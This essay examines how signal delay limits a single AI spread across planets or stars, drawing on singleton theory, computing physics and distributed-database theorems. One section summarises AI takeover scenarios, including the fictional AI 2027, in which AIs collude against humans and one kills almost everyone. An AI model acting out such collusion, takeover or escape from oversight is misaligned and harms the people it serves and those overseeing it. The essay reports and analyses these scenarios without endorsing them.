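# Communication delay and physical distance as limits on a unified AI

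## What does it mean for one AI to span a large distance?

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 299,792 kilometres in a second. An artificial intelligence (AI) housed in one building can ignore that limit for nearly every purpose, but one with parts on several planets or around several stars cannot. Each part knows only what the others were doing some time ago, and any instruction it receives is based on information that was already out of date when it reached the sender. Delay, or latency, is the time a signal takes to travel one way between two parts of a system. The round-trip delay, which covers a question and its answer, is twice as long.

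Writers on the long-term future of AI often imagine a single AI that comes to govern the Earth and then spreads to the stars. Whether it could stay single depends partly on physics and partly on computing, evolution and politics. It also depends a good deal on what "single" means, which isn't obvious.

Suppose an AI has sent a part of itself to a star four light-years away, and that part faces an emergency, such as a failing reactor or an unexpected obstacle in its path. A call for help would take four years to reach home and the reply another four, so the part would wait at least eight years for an answer. It may carry instructions for emergencies, but it still has to judge which of them fits this one. It is an autonomous part, which here means a component that must decide and act without waiting for the rest of the system.

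Present spacecraft mostly avoid this position by waiting. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes how a probe in trouble enters safe mode, how a Mars rover stops before an unexpected obstacle or backs away from it, and how both wait for orders from mission control when something new turns up. A probe to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would not have that option. It would have to repair its own faults during the flight, then steer into orbit in a double-star system, release smaller probes and decide which of them should get its attention first.

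Even at the distance of Mars, a spacecraft sometimes cannot wait for instructions from Earth. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that when Mars is 13 light-minutes away, the operators of the Mars Express orbiter learn of a fault 13 minutes after it happens, and a reply sent immediately takes another 13 minutes to arrive. An orbiter can often wait out those 26 minutes, but a lander cannot. When the Perseverance rover reached Mars in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes each way, so it had to land itself, according to the trade site New Space Economy.

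### How long signals take

The table gives the one-way delay over distances from a single building to the nearest large galaxy.

| Path | Distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Across a large data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond in vacuum, about 1.5 in optical fibre |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds in vacuum, about 100 in optical fibre |
| Earth to the Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds |
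| Earth to Mars at its nearest | 54.6 million km | 3 minutes 2 seconds |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes 17 seconds |
| Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 light-years | 4.24 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |
| Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | about 2.5 million years |

The distance to the Moon comes from Royal Museums Greenwich's *How far away is the Moon from the Earth?*, the Mars delays from New Space Economy, and the distance to Proxima Centauri from the IAU Office of Astronomy for Education's *Glossary term* on that star. The remaining rows use round textbook distances divided by the speed of light. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre. The Mars rows differ slightly from widely quoted figures. NASA puts the delay at about 4 minutes for 35 million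 miles and about 24 minutes for 250 million, but dividing those distances by the speed of light gives 3.1 and 22.4 minutes.

Most of the trouble comes from the gap between the fifth row and the sixth. Proxima Centauri is about a hundred thousand times as far off as Mars at its farthest, and nothing that an AI might want to settle lies in between except the outer Solar System. So an expanding AI would not have much chance to get used to longer delays by degrees. It would go from minutes and hours straight to years. (For a mind that thinks faster than a human one every row lasts longer, an effect for which the essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* uses the phrase "subjective speed of light".)

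### Mind, goals and control

People who speak of "one AI" may have any of three things in view, and delay does not affect them equally.

An AI has unity of mind if its parts exchange information fast enough to think as one process. It has unity of goals if its parts pursue the same ends, whether or not they are in contact. It has unity of control if one authority can direct or correct the parts. Any of these can exist without the other two, but they usually occur together on a single computer, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

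In the simplest case, the parts of an AI share only goals. Two copies of one program, launched in opposite directions without radios, have the same goals and will keep them as long as nothing changes either copy. But they think separately, and if one went wrong, the other could not stop it.

Governments usually have control without a shared mind or shared goals. According to The Space Review, messages took months to cross an ocean in the age of sail, and trade and command both depended on trust in the meantime. A colonial governor thought for himself and often had his own goals, but the crown could still recall him. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a broadly similar proposal for space, in which colonies with very different ways of life would all live under one short code of law.

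A mind without the other two is harder to picture, though most people have some experience of wanting incompatible things. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives an example. Its AI researcher, Agent-4, has competing drives left over from training. It cannot easily tell which of its preferences are its real goals, and it has no way to put its drives in order until it learns to read and rewrite its own circuits. This case is a little less clean than the other two, since a mind that acts at all must somehow have put one drive ahead of the others.

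Delay most directly limits an AI's ability to think as a single mind, because its parts must exchange signals to do so, and greater intelligence can't make those signals travel faster. Delay limits control less, since a late correction can still work if the part receiving it has not already done something irreversible or become strong enough to refuse. Parts can share goals without exchanging signals, but much of the disagreement about AI in space is about whether those goals would last without communication.

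### Bostrom's singleton

A world under one ruler, AI or otherwise, is usually called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applies the term to any world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. He writes that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

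This definition is based on control, and it covers more than the phrase "single agency" suggests. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine of this kind might do so little from day to day that those living under it would hardly notice it.

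A singleton also doesn't have to be a single mind. In a message to a mailing list on 22 November 1998, when he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". One mind might be in charge, or many, including human minds. At that stage he was thinking more about what he called global efficiency. His example of a world *without* a singleton was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which rival colonists race across space and burn up resources that they would all have done better to save. A singleton could prevent that waste by stopping the race.

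Two cases in the 2005 note extend the idea further. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency "in the broad sense". In the other, a self-enforcing moral code requires followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents have adopted it, and provided that they can detect and punish cheating, it is in the remaining agents' own interest to join, until everybody has. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate what a whole world does, that world is also a singleton, even though it has no ruler.

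Distance creates problems for both of these cases. Cultures that merely agree have unity of goals, but it is not clear what would give them the first of Bostrom's powers, the ability to prevent threats. Presumably they would all move against a dissenter, since they want the same thing, but if the dissenter is a thousand light-years away, they will hear of it a thousand years late. The self-enforcing code has the same weakness, because Bostrom makes it conditional on monitoring and enforcement being feasible, and both get harder as the delay grows. Shared values therefore do not guarantee that an AI with distant copies will remain a singleton, since the copies might share those values perfectly for a long time and still have no means of dealing with the first one that stopped.

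Bostrom mentions distance twice. He says a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. He also says many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were out of causal contact, meaning so far apart that nothing that happened in one could ever affect another.

Nearly everything in the table falls between those two remarks. A colony at Proxima Centauri is in causal contact with Earth and is close by the standards of this subject. If the colony is independent, Earth's ruler is not a singleton. Otherwise, the ruler has to head off threats there with a round-trip delay of about eight and a half years. Bostrom doesn't specify how prompt control must be to count as "effective". He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that one with good enough surveillance and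 security technology might be perpetually stable. That stability is much more doubtful between stars than on one planet.

### Probes that copy themselves

An AI spreading to more than a handful of stars would probably not build every spacecraft at home. The standard proposal is the self-replicating probe. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, define it as a spacecraft that can copy itself using material it finds on planets, moons or asteroids. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who developed the theory of self-replicating machines on which it is based. Nobody has built one, but engineers have sketched designs since at least Freitas (1980), who allowed about a thousand years per generation in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. Borgue and Hein cite an estimate that probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light could number in the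 millions across the Milky Way after about half a million years. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that such probes are the rational way to explore a galaxy and that each would need a capable AI on board to function.

### From a takeover on Earth to an empire in space

Many accounts of AI catastrophe end with one AI in charge of everything. According to *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement, could form a singleton and might destroy civilisation when it comes to power.

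AI 2027 describes the steps in detail. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which runs as 400,000 copies with a common memory bank, "a near-perfect hive mind". Agent-5 strikes a deal at human expense with China's AI, which has somewhat different aims. Together they design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and has no rival. In 2030 it kills almost everyone. By 2035 its robots have spread through the Solar System, and the story ends with the distances beyond it, four light-years to Alpha Centauri and twenty-five thousand to the edge of the galaxy.

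Up to that last line, every decisive step happens where delays are short. According to a note to the scenario, the AI company's separate campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other, apart from a few milliseconds of delay in the fibre. The two AIs also merge at short range, which works because each side can watch the other replace its old hardware and can fight back at once if the other cheats. Neither arrangement carries over to an interstellar domain, where a signal takes more than eight years to reach even the nearest star and return.

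Whether the AI stays unified after the takeover is therefore a separate question, and people commonly assume that it does. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes this assumption as the belief that the winning AI becomes so stable, and so good at correcting its own errors, that it can fill its future light cone (roughly, everything that a signal leaving now could ever reach) with perfect copies of itself that spread its values throughout. If that is right, whatever one AI happens to want in the decade when it takes over determines the fate of galaxies. Otherwise, the takeover leads to many powers descended from one AI, which may have different goals and can trade with or fight one another.

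It is hard to say whether a singleton or a world of many independent powers would be worse. Bostrom's main worry about a bad singleton is that a whole civilisation goes bad with it, because there is no healthier neighbour to overtake it or take in refugees. A world of many powers would have neighbours, but it would also have the arms races and the scramble for resources that made him think a singleton might be worth having.

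None of this offers much protection to people on Earth. An AI carrying out a takeover like the one in AI 2027 would finish before it faced any significant delay longer than a fraction of a second. The speed of light could only limit how far the AI's rule extended afterwards, and perhaps make it hesitate to send out distant copies of itself if it distrusted them.

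## How large can a single mind be before its parts must think separately?

The human brain is a slow distributed system. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second, so a signal can cross the brain's roughly 0.1 metres in about a millisecond. A neuron takes about as long to fire and recover, so signals from the far side of the brain are delayed by only about one firing cycle. This is presumably part of the reason a brain can work as one thing.

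The size at which a mind must break up depends on how long signals take to cross it compared with how long its parts take to do something, so no single distance applies to every mind. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a machine's components were as slow as neurons but signalled with light, it could be 300 kilometres wide, and its opposite ends could communicate with no more delay than those of a brain. If the components ran a million times faster, each step would last a nanosecond, and the machine would have to fit within about 0.3 metres to keep the same ratio of signal time to step time.

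Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses this comparison as a ratio, S:

S = length of the system ÷ (signal speed × time for one step)

S is the number of steps that a part completes while a signal crosses the system. It is about 1 for the brain. For a microprocessor of 1999, it was between 0.001 and 0.01, so signals crossed the chip in a small fraction of a step. Sandberg gives a value of about 3 for the internet, close to the brain's, but this holds only if one step lasts about a millisecond. With the nanosecond steps of a processor, S for the same network would be about 3 million.

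The brain shows that a ratio of about 1 is good enough for a mind, but physics doesn't rule out a higher one. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the brain's own ratio anywhere between 0.1 and 10. The tolerable ratio also depends on the work. A minute's delay would ruin a video call but not an email. The ratio can be very high for parts that rarely communicate.

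### Which step to time

The size limit depends heavily on which process is timed. The 300 kilometres above are based on the firing of single neurons, which takes about a millisecond, but a thought takes longer. Sandberg points out that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and on that basis he estimates that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres before delay begins to slow it down.

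Two other writers have set limits on the delay in conversation between separate minds. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of "ems", software emulations of human brains that can run at different speeds. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the delay is shorter than their reaction time, which for ems running at a thousand times human speed means staying within 15 kilometres of each other. Keith Henson, a veteran of the space-settlement movement, is more lenient in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, allowing two subjective seconds for a reply, as on a poor telephone line.

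The table scales each limit to other speeds.

| Test | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal crosses in one neural cycle (1 ms) | 300 km | 300 m | 0.3 m |
| A signal crosses in one act of the whole mind (0.1 s, Sandberg) | 30,000 km | 30 km | 30 m |
| A reply arrives within a reaction time (0.1 s, Hanson) | 15,000 km | 15 km | 15 m |
| A reply arrives within 2 seconds (Henson) | 300,000 km | 300 km | 300 m |

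Under the looser of the two tests for a single mind, a mind running at human speed could just about cover the Earth but not include the Moon. A mind running a million times faster would have to fit inside a large building.

### Experienced delay

Seen from inside a fast mind, the same limit appears as a longer wait:

experienced delay = physical delay × speed-up

A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that is 67,000 subjective seconds, or about 19 hours. Mars at its nearest is almost six subjective years away, and the nearest star is over 4 million.

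Communication delay would separate the parts of a mind even if waiting did not bore them. A machine could pause itself while it waited, or feel no impatience at all. One reader of Henson's essay objected that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years of his expedition, and that a fast mind could likewise fill its time by managing a thousand times as many projects. That seems right, but the parts would still be working separately. The formula measures how much thinking each side can do between messages, and a part that does 4 million years of thinking before it hears from the others is not thinking with them.

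At a million-fold speed-up, the subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit is about 63 years. Henson mistakenly gives it as 2,169 years, which he considers a long response time for a single polity, and he gives up on the idea of surrounding a star with computers. A wait of 63 years is still far too long for a conversation, but it is less obviously too long for a government.

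Speed-ups of this order come up often in the literature. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Bostrom imagines a brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, although a fall of one metre would last only a little over an hour at that speed. At a million times human speed, the emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

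According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's book, he also suggests that such a mind could cope with the slowness of everything around it partly by being very tiny, or by living in a virtual world. The same chapter lists the advantages of digital hardware over the brain, including components about ten million times faster than neurons and signals about two million times faster than those in nerves. Since the components gain about five times more speed than the signals do, a brain-sized machine running at full speed would have a delay ratio about five times worse than the brain's. To match the brain's ratio, it would have to shrink to two or three centimetres.

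### Sandberg's three giant computers

Enthusiasts in the 1990s nicknamed planet-sized computers "Jupiter brains". In 1999, Sandberg sketched three very large computing objects and worked out the delay ratio for each.

| Design | Size | Time for one step | Largest unit with S = 1 | S for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the Earth's mass | 9,000 km radius | 10⁻¹² s | 0.3 mm | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
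| Uranos, a swarm of machines around a Sun-like star | 150 million km radius | 10⁻¹² s | 0.3 mm | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos, a ball of quark matter, far denser than any ordinary matter | about 100 km | about 10⁻²⁴ s | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ m | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos is the smallest of the three by a wide margin, and yet it is the most scattered. A signal crosses it in well under a millisecond, but its parts work at the pace of nuclear reactions and would take hundreds of billions of billions of steps in the meantime. (It is also the least believable. That much mass in so small a ball would ordinarily be a black hole, and Sandberg relies on extreme rotation to hold it up.)

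Zeus is closer to what people usually mean by a planet-sized intellect. Each of its nodes, a cube 0.3 millimetres wide, can work as a unit, but a message to a distant node takes 40 billion steps to arrive. Even if only one link in a hundred went far, the cables would take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, so Zeus would be a layer of processors 1,350 metres thick around a planet-sized mass of wiring. Brains face a milder version of the same problem. According to The Scientist's *How is information transmitted in large animals*, the neuroscientist Samuel Wang and his team compared animals from shrews to humpback whales in 2008 and found a trade-off between signalling speed and volume, since thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but quickly use up space.

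Sandberg's totals for Zeus are less reliable than his ratios. He gives it 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but a layer of the stated thickness would hold only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes of the stated size. His estimate of 10⁴⁹ operations a second is too high by the same factor of a billion. The delay ratio doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so this error doesn't affect it.

### Small and fast, or large and layered

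According to Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), advanced thinkers who wanted to be both quick and coherent would keep their technology small, because light travels only a short distance between one computing step and the next. In a 10-gigahertz computer, that distance is just over an inch.

Smallness limits how much information a mind can take into account. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, observes that a computation lasting a time t can only involve parts closer together than light travels in that time. (The paper prints this distance as t divided by the speed of light, but it should be t multiplied by it.) The computation can use at most the information that fits into a sphere of that radius, so the limit grows with the cube of t. Halving the time for a decision cuts the limit to an eighth. A decision made in a nanosecond can use information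 from within 30 centimetres, and one made in a millisecond can use information from within 300 kilometres.

Heat also limits size. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates the maximum size of a ball of computing material that cools only by radiating from its surface. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a power density the post bases on present chips, the radius cannot exceed 29 centimetres, even at 3,600 kelvin, about as hot as any molecular material can get before it melts. At the power density of a human brain, the limit is about 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant allows a larger ball, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the signal paths.

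Slower components give off less heat, so a machine built from them can be much larger. In the post's model, the larger machine is less unified, because its size grows faster than the largest region that can stay in step. Cutting the speed to about 3 per cent reduces the heat a thousandfold and lets the machine's radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Each step leaves more time for signals to travel, but that region becomes only about 32 times wider. The machine therefore contains some 30,000 times as many separate regions. A designer could avoid this by slowing the machine down without enlarging it, but would then have less reason to slow it down.

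The remaining possibility is for small regions to work fast and combine their results slowly. Sandberg notes that the brain already does this. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower systems regulate them. People then consciously take credit for actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. Companies work in a similar way. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as fast as any other person, but the company as a whole contributes nothing at that moment. It did its thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, in developing the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

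Sandberg conjectures that a mind with many more layers than the brain could be far larger and still have a high-level unity. In the brain, an act of the whole mind takes about a hundred times longer than the firing of a neuron. If every layer could be a hundred times slower than the one below it, Zeus would need five or six layers to bridge its ratio of 40 billion, which does not seem outlandish. But part of the support for this conjecture is weak. Sandberg mentions that people still feel like one mind after the removal of the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. This may show that a mind can survive a great deal of separation, or equally that people's feeling of being one mind is poor evidence that they are.

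The layers still depend on autonomous parts, because the lower layers act before any information reaches the top. The top layer still influences habits and policies, but only slowly.

### Could a large mind simply think slowly?

One objection is that a mind need not be fast. A mind with a four-year delay across it could take its steps four years apart and keep the same ratio of delay to step time as a brain.

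This is physically sound, but such large minds would think extremely slowly. If a mind stretched from the Sun to Proxima Centauri and took 4.24 years over each step that a neuron completes in a millisecond, it would need about 4,200 years for one second of human thought. A mind as wide as the Milky Way would need 100 million years. If it had started at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it would have had a little over two minutes of thought by now, or just under four hours by the looser test, which times an act of the whole mind.

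Slowness is less of a disadvantage in some respects than one might expect. In Hanson's analysis, the hardware cost of an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The same money therefore buys one very fast mind or many slow ones, with about the same total amount of thinking. A slow mind can also consult more widely before it decides. It might do perfectly well on questions whose answers stay the same for millennia, such as which stars will last longest.

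A slow mind does badly wherever something can happen between two of its steps. Hanson's ems can retire cheaply by running very slowly, but how long they last then depends on the stability of the fast civilisation around them. A slow mind with a fast rival is worse off. A question sent from Earth to Proxima and its answer take eight and a half years. In that time, a rival in one building, running a million times faster than a human, has 8.5 million subjective years to think and plan. Sandberg gives a present-day example from financial trading. Delays there shrank from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds in 2010, and a lead of one millisecond has reportedly been worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

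Speed is not always decisive, though. Ships, factories and experiments do not move faster because someone is thinking about them faster, and Sandberg warns that a quick decision may rest on too little data. Henson expects uploaded humans to run as fast as their hardware allows, because quick wits are attractive, and to end up in communities a few hundred metres wide in the deep ocean, where the water can cool them. He sees no future for brains even as large as the Moon. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a million-fold speed should cost a million times as much, and that people have never needed instant conversation to form a community. They had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and they still have many separate cultures now that messages are instant. This is a good answer about societies, which can share values or a government across long delays,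 but it does not apply to a single mind, which needs quick exchange between its parts.

A large, slow mind needs local units that can respond to emergencies before its next step, which makes it a layered mind rather than a purely slow one. The local units may be smaller, but they can think through a problem many times before the whole mind registers it. Sandberg compares this with an empire whose province rebels. If the province can fortify itself and raise an army before troops arrive from the capital, the empire cannot hold it. Empires traditionally dealt with this problem by giving power to local governors. When local processing speeds up and communication does not, the case for delegating gets stronger, but so does the risk that the local units will break away.

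Rules set in advance can help, much as a constitution changes slowly but still restrains politics. But they cover only what their makers foresaw. Sandberg points out that the automatic circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling market stop the events described in their rules and may let anything else through.

If a mind is spread between stars, making its centre the fastest part gives the centre more time to think, but the information it receives is just as old and its instructions still take years to arrive. Hanson expects managers among ems to run fast, and speed could also make em rulers stronger than human ones. But his ems live in a few dense cities, where a fast ruler is close to what it rules.

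The faster a local unit is, the more it gives up by staying loyal to the whole system, although speed alone does not make it disloyal. The slowest participant in any exchange sets the pace, so a unit that waits for the whole system loses most of the benefit of its speed.

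## What does a computer system give up when its parts are far apart?

A distributed database keeps copies of the same records in different places, so that people nearby get quick answers and the records survive a fire at any one site. When one copy changes, the others disagree with it until the change reaches them. Engineers who build these databases have therefore long had to decide when a local machine should wait for the rest of the system and when it should go ahead alone. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what such a system can guarantee, which let us say fairly exactly when distance forces a part to act on its own.

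### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. The initials gave the result its name. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002, using these definitions:

- Consistency means that the system behaves as if a single machine held the only copy and dealt with requests one at a time. Anyone who reads a record after a change is complete gets the new version.
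- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. There is no time limit.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

In the proof, the machines are split into an eastern and a western group, and the network loses every message between them. A user in the east changes a record from 0 to 1. To stay available, the eastern machines must confirm the change, even though they cannot send it to the west. A user in the west then reads the record. The western machines have received the same messages as if the record had never changed, in which case the right answer would be 0. They must answer, so they return 0, which is wrong. Better software would not help, because no program can respond to a change it has received no information about. The western machines can avoid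 the error only by refusing to answer, which makes the system unavailable.

Clocks limit the problem but don't remove it. If every message that isn't lost arrives within a known time, a machine can send a query and wait twice that time, plus a little for processing. If no reply has come by then, it can conclude that a message was lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that such a system can give consistent answers whenever the network works and risk stale ones only when the network fails. A machine near the Sun that queried one at Proxima Centauri would have to wait about eight and a half years before concluding that a message was lost.

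Brewer argued in *CAP Twelve Years Later* that designers who plan for partitions can get a good part of all three properties in the CAP theorem. He therefore called "pick two of three", which is often used to summarise the theorem, misleading.

### When the link works but is slow

Strictly speaking, the CAP theorem is about lost messages, not distance. A reliable radio link to Proxima is not a partition, and an answer that arrives eight years late still satisfies the definition of availability. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), Gilbert and Lynch acknowledged that a late enough response is in practice as bad as none, and that a message delayed long enough may as well be lost.

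An extension called PACELC accounts for slow links. If there is a partition (P), a system must choose between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), it must choose between latency (L) and consistency (C). The second choice applies even on a network that never fails, where either users wait while distant copies are updated or some of them see old data.

The argument behind the CAP theorem also gives the minimum wait. Suppose that a change at one site takes a time w to complete, and that reading the record at another site takes a time r. Someone starts to read just as the change is complete. If w and r together are shorter than the one-way delay d, no signal about the change can have arrived by the time the read ends, and the answer will be out of date. Consistency therefore requires

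w + r ≥ d

A designer can choose how to divide the delay between reads and writes. Google Cloud's Spanner database, for example, has an optional "read lease" that speeds up distant reads of current data but slows down writes. For a system stretching from the Sun to Proxima Centauri, the read and write times must add up to at least 4.24 years.

A part has to act alone if its decision depends on something that may have changed elsewhere and its deadline comes before news of the change could arrive.

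### Agreement by majority vote

Many systems that guarantee consistency settle each change by a majority vote among the copies. One copy usually serves as leader. It numbers each proposed change and sends it to the other copies, which record it and reply. The change is final once more than half of the copies, counting the leader, have recorded it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one copy, so two conflicting changes cannot both become final. For the same reason, a new leader that consults a majority will find a record of every change that is already final. If a network failure splits the group, only a side with a majority can keep accepting changes.

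Every decision takes at least one round trip between the leader and the nearest copies needed for a majority, because the leader must wait for their replies. A user far from the leader also waits for the request to reach the leader and the result to come back.

A leader can also stop responding, and the other copies may have no way to tell whether it has failed or is merely slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if even one machine may stop without warning, no protocol can guarantee that the rest will ever reach a decision. Their proof assumes a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on delivery time and no synchronised clocks. It first finds a starting position from which either decision is still possible. It then shows that some order of deliveries can always lead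 to another undecided position, so the machines may never decide.

This result proves that endless indecision is possible, but not that it is likely, and the paper itself says that the problem may still be solvable in practice. Protocols can solve it by using more realistic assumptions about timing, or by requiring a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty. According to Gilbert and Lynch, agreement is possible if the network eventually delivers messages on time for long enough and fewer than half of the machines have crashed.

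This theorem also doesn't apply to interstellar distance itself, because a delay like the one to Proxima is long but predictable. When delays are known, the machines can always reach agreement, but they need f + 1 rounds of messages if up to f of them may crash. Three sites, each four light-years from the other two, would need two rounds, or eight years, to make one decision safely if one site might fail.

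### A database that spans the Earth

Google built Spanner to behave like a single machine while running in data centres around the world. Spanner stamps each change with a time, using GPS receivers and atomic clocks (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013, *Spanner*). The clocks disagree slightly, typically by 1 to 7 milliseconds when the paper appeared, so the software holds back each change until its timestamp is certainly in the past.

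With copies less than a millisecond apart, a change took about 14 milliseconds, roughly 10 for the vote and 4 for the clocks. Google's advertising database had two copies on the US west coast and three on the east coast. Its reads took 8.7 milliseconds on average, changes at a single site took 72.3, and changes involving several sites took 103. The slow changes were acceptable because reads outnumbered changes by about 340 to one.

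Google still keeps the voting copies close together, generally less than a thousand miles apart, according to Google Cloud's *Instance configurations*. Even the set-ups that span three continents keep every voting copy in the United States, and their copies in Europe and Taiwan can be read but don't vote. When the retailer Wayfair tested one of these set-ups from Frankfurt, delays were up to 15 times longer than with its existing database, according to Wayfair's *Quantifying Google Cloud Spanner’s Geographic Latency* (2020).

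Spanner therefore keeps copies of its data around the world but places the copies that vote on changes close together. An interstellar AI could do the same, with all the voting copies in the Solar System and a read-only copy at a colony near Proxima. The colony would have an accurate record of every decision up to 4.24 years ago, but it would need about eight and a half years to get a change approved.

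Spreading the votes between the two stars would be worse. In one of Google's tests, engineers shut down every server in the leaders' zone without warning. Reads fell almost to zero and took about ten seconds to recover, because each leader's term lasted ten seconds and no replacement could take over until it ended. A term has to be longer than the round trip, or it would expire before the votes arrived. If neither star had a majority by itself, terms would have to be longer than eight and a half years, and if a leader failed, the system could be without one for about that long.

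### One budget, two stars

Suppose an AI has one site at the Sun and another at Proxima, and has decided that the two should launch no more than 100 probes in total. Each site can build probes from local material, so the limit is just a number that both draw on, like the balance of a joint bank account.

The sites could ask each other before every launch. This would keep the total from exceeding 100, but each launch would wait eight and a half years for an answer, and a broken link would stop all launches. With good clocks, the sites could halve the wait by continuously reporting their planned launches to each other. After 4.24 years, a site would have received every plan that the other had made before its own. Both sites could then use a fixed rule, such as first come first served, to work out which launches fit under the limit. But if the reports stopped, neither site could tell how many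 launches the other had planned.

The two sites could instead divide the budget in advance and take 50 launches each. Neither would have to wait, and the limit would hold even if the link failed for good. But they might divide the budget badly. If Proxima turned out to have 80 worthwhile targets and the Sun only 10, the two sites would launch 60 probes, miss 30 good targets and leave 40 launches unused. The Sun's site could transfer 30 launches by crossing them off its own share and then telling Proxima, which could use them 4.24 years later. If that message were lost, neither site could use those launches, but the total would stay within the limit.

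Alternatively, each site could launch whenever its latest figures showed budget remaining, and the sites could reconcile their figures later. No launch would be delayed, but for the first 4.24 years neither site would see the other's launches. Each could therefore use the entire budget of 100, and the total could reach 200. With ten such sites, it could reach 1,000.

Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline reservation system that relies on slightly old seat counts while most of a plane is empty and needs fresher ones as it fills up. The two sites could likewise launch probes freely at first and consult each other about the last few. But this works only if launches are slow compared with the delay. If either site could launch 100 probes in four years, the figures would never be fresh enough.

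### What can be merged afterwards

Some records don't need this care because they use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), whose copies merge automatically. The merging rule has to give the same result whatever order the updates arrive in, even if some arrive twice. The simplest example is a list of discovered planets that only grows, since two copies can merge by pooling their entries. To count probe launches, each site keeps its own tally. Every copy stores the highest tally it has received from each site and adds these to get the total. Once all the messages have arrived, both sites will agree on the total.

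Automatic merging makes the copies match, but it doesn't enforce a limit, so they may end up agreeing that they have launched 160 when the limit was 100. *Safety and Liveness* (2012) makes the general point that eventual agreement guarantees that something good will happen in the end, but doesn't prevent bad things from happening in the meantime.

The damage can often be repaired. According to the InfoQ version of Brewer's article, a system that has a lasting record of the operations on both sides can find the ones that broke a rule and correct them. A site that overspent can repay the money, and if two sites gave different stars the same name, one site can rename its star.

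Launching a probe is much harder to undo. If the probe flew at a tenth of the speed of light, it would be about 0.4 light-years away when its home site learned that the total was too high. A radio order to stop would overtake it within six months, but would work only if the probe was still receiving signals, still obeyed them, and had enough fuel to brake. A radio message that gave away a secret would be even harder to undo, because nothing can overtake it.

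A sensible policy would be to act at once when a mistake is easy to repair and to wait otherwise. Online shops already work roughly like this. A shopping cart may occasionally lose an item, but the billing records have to be right. The policy fails when waiting is also irreversible, as it would be for a colony in the path of an asteroid, which could undo neither a launch nor the impact.

### Old information and different goals

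In all of these proofs, the machines follow their program faithfully. The western machines that answered 0 did so as faithfully as the eastern ones, but they had older information. Fischer and colleagues exclude machines that behave erratically or send malicious messages. The theorems show that distant parts must either wait or decide locally on information that may be out of date, but they give no reason to expect those parts to develop different goals.

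A fixed goal may even be one of the easier things for distant sites to share, because each site can store a copy. Gilbert and Lynch likewise exempt services whose answer never changes, such as one that returns π to 100 decimal places, because each machine can store the answer and never has to consult the others.

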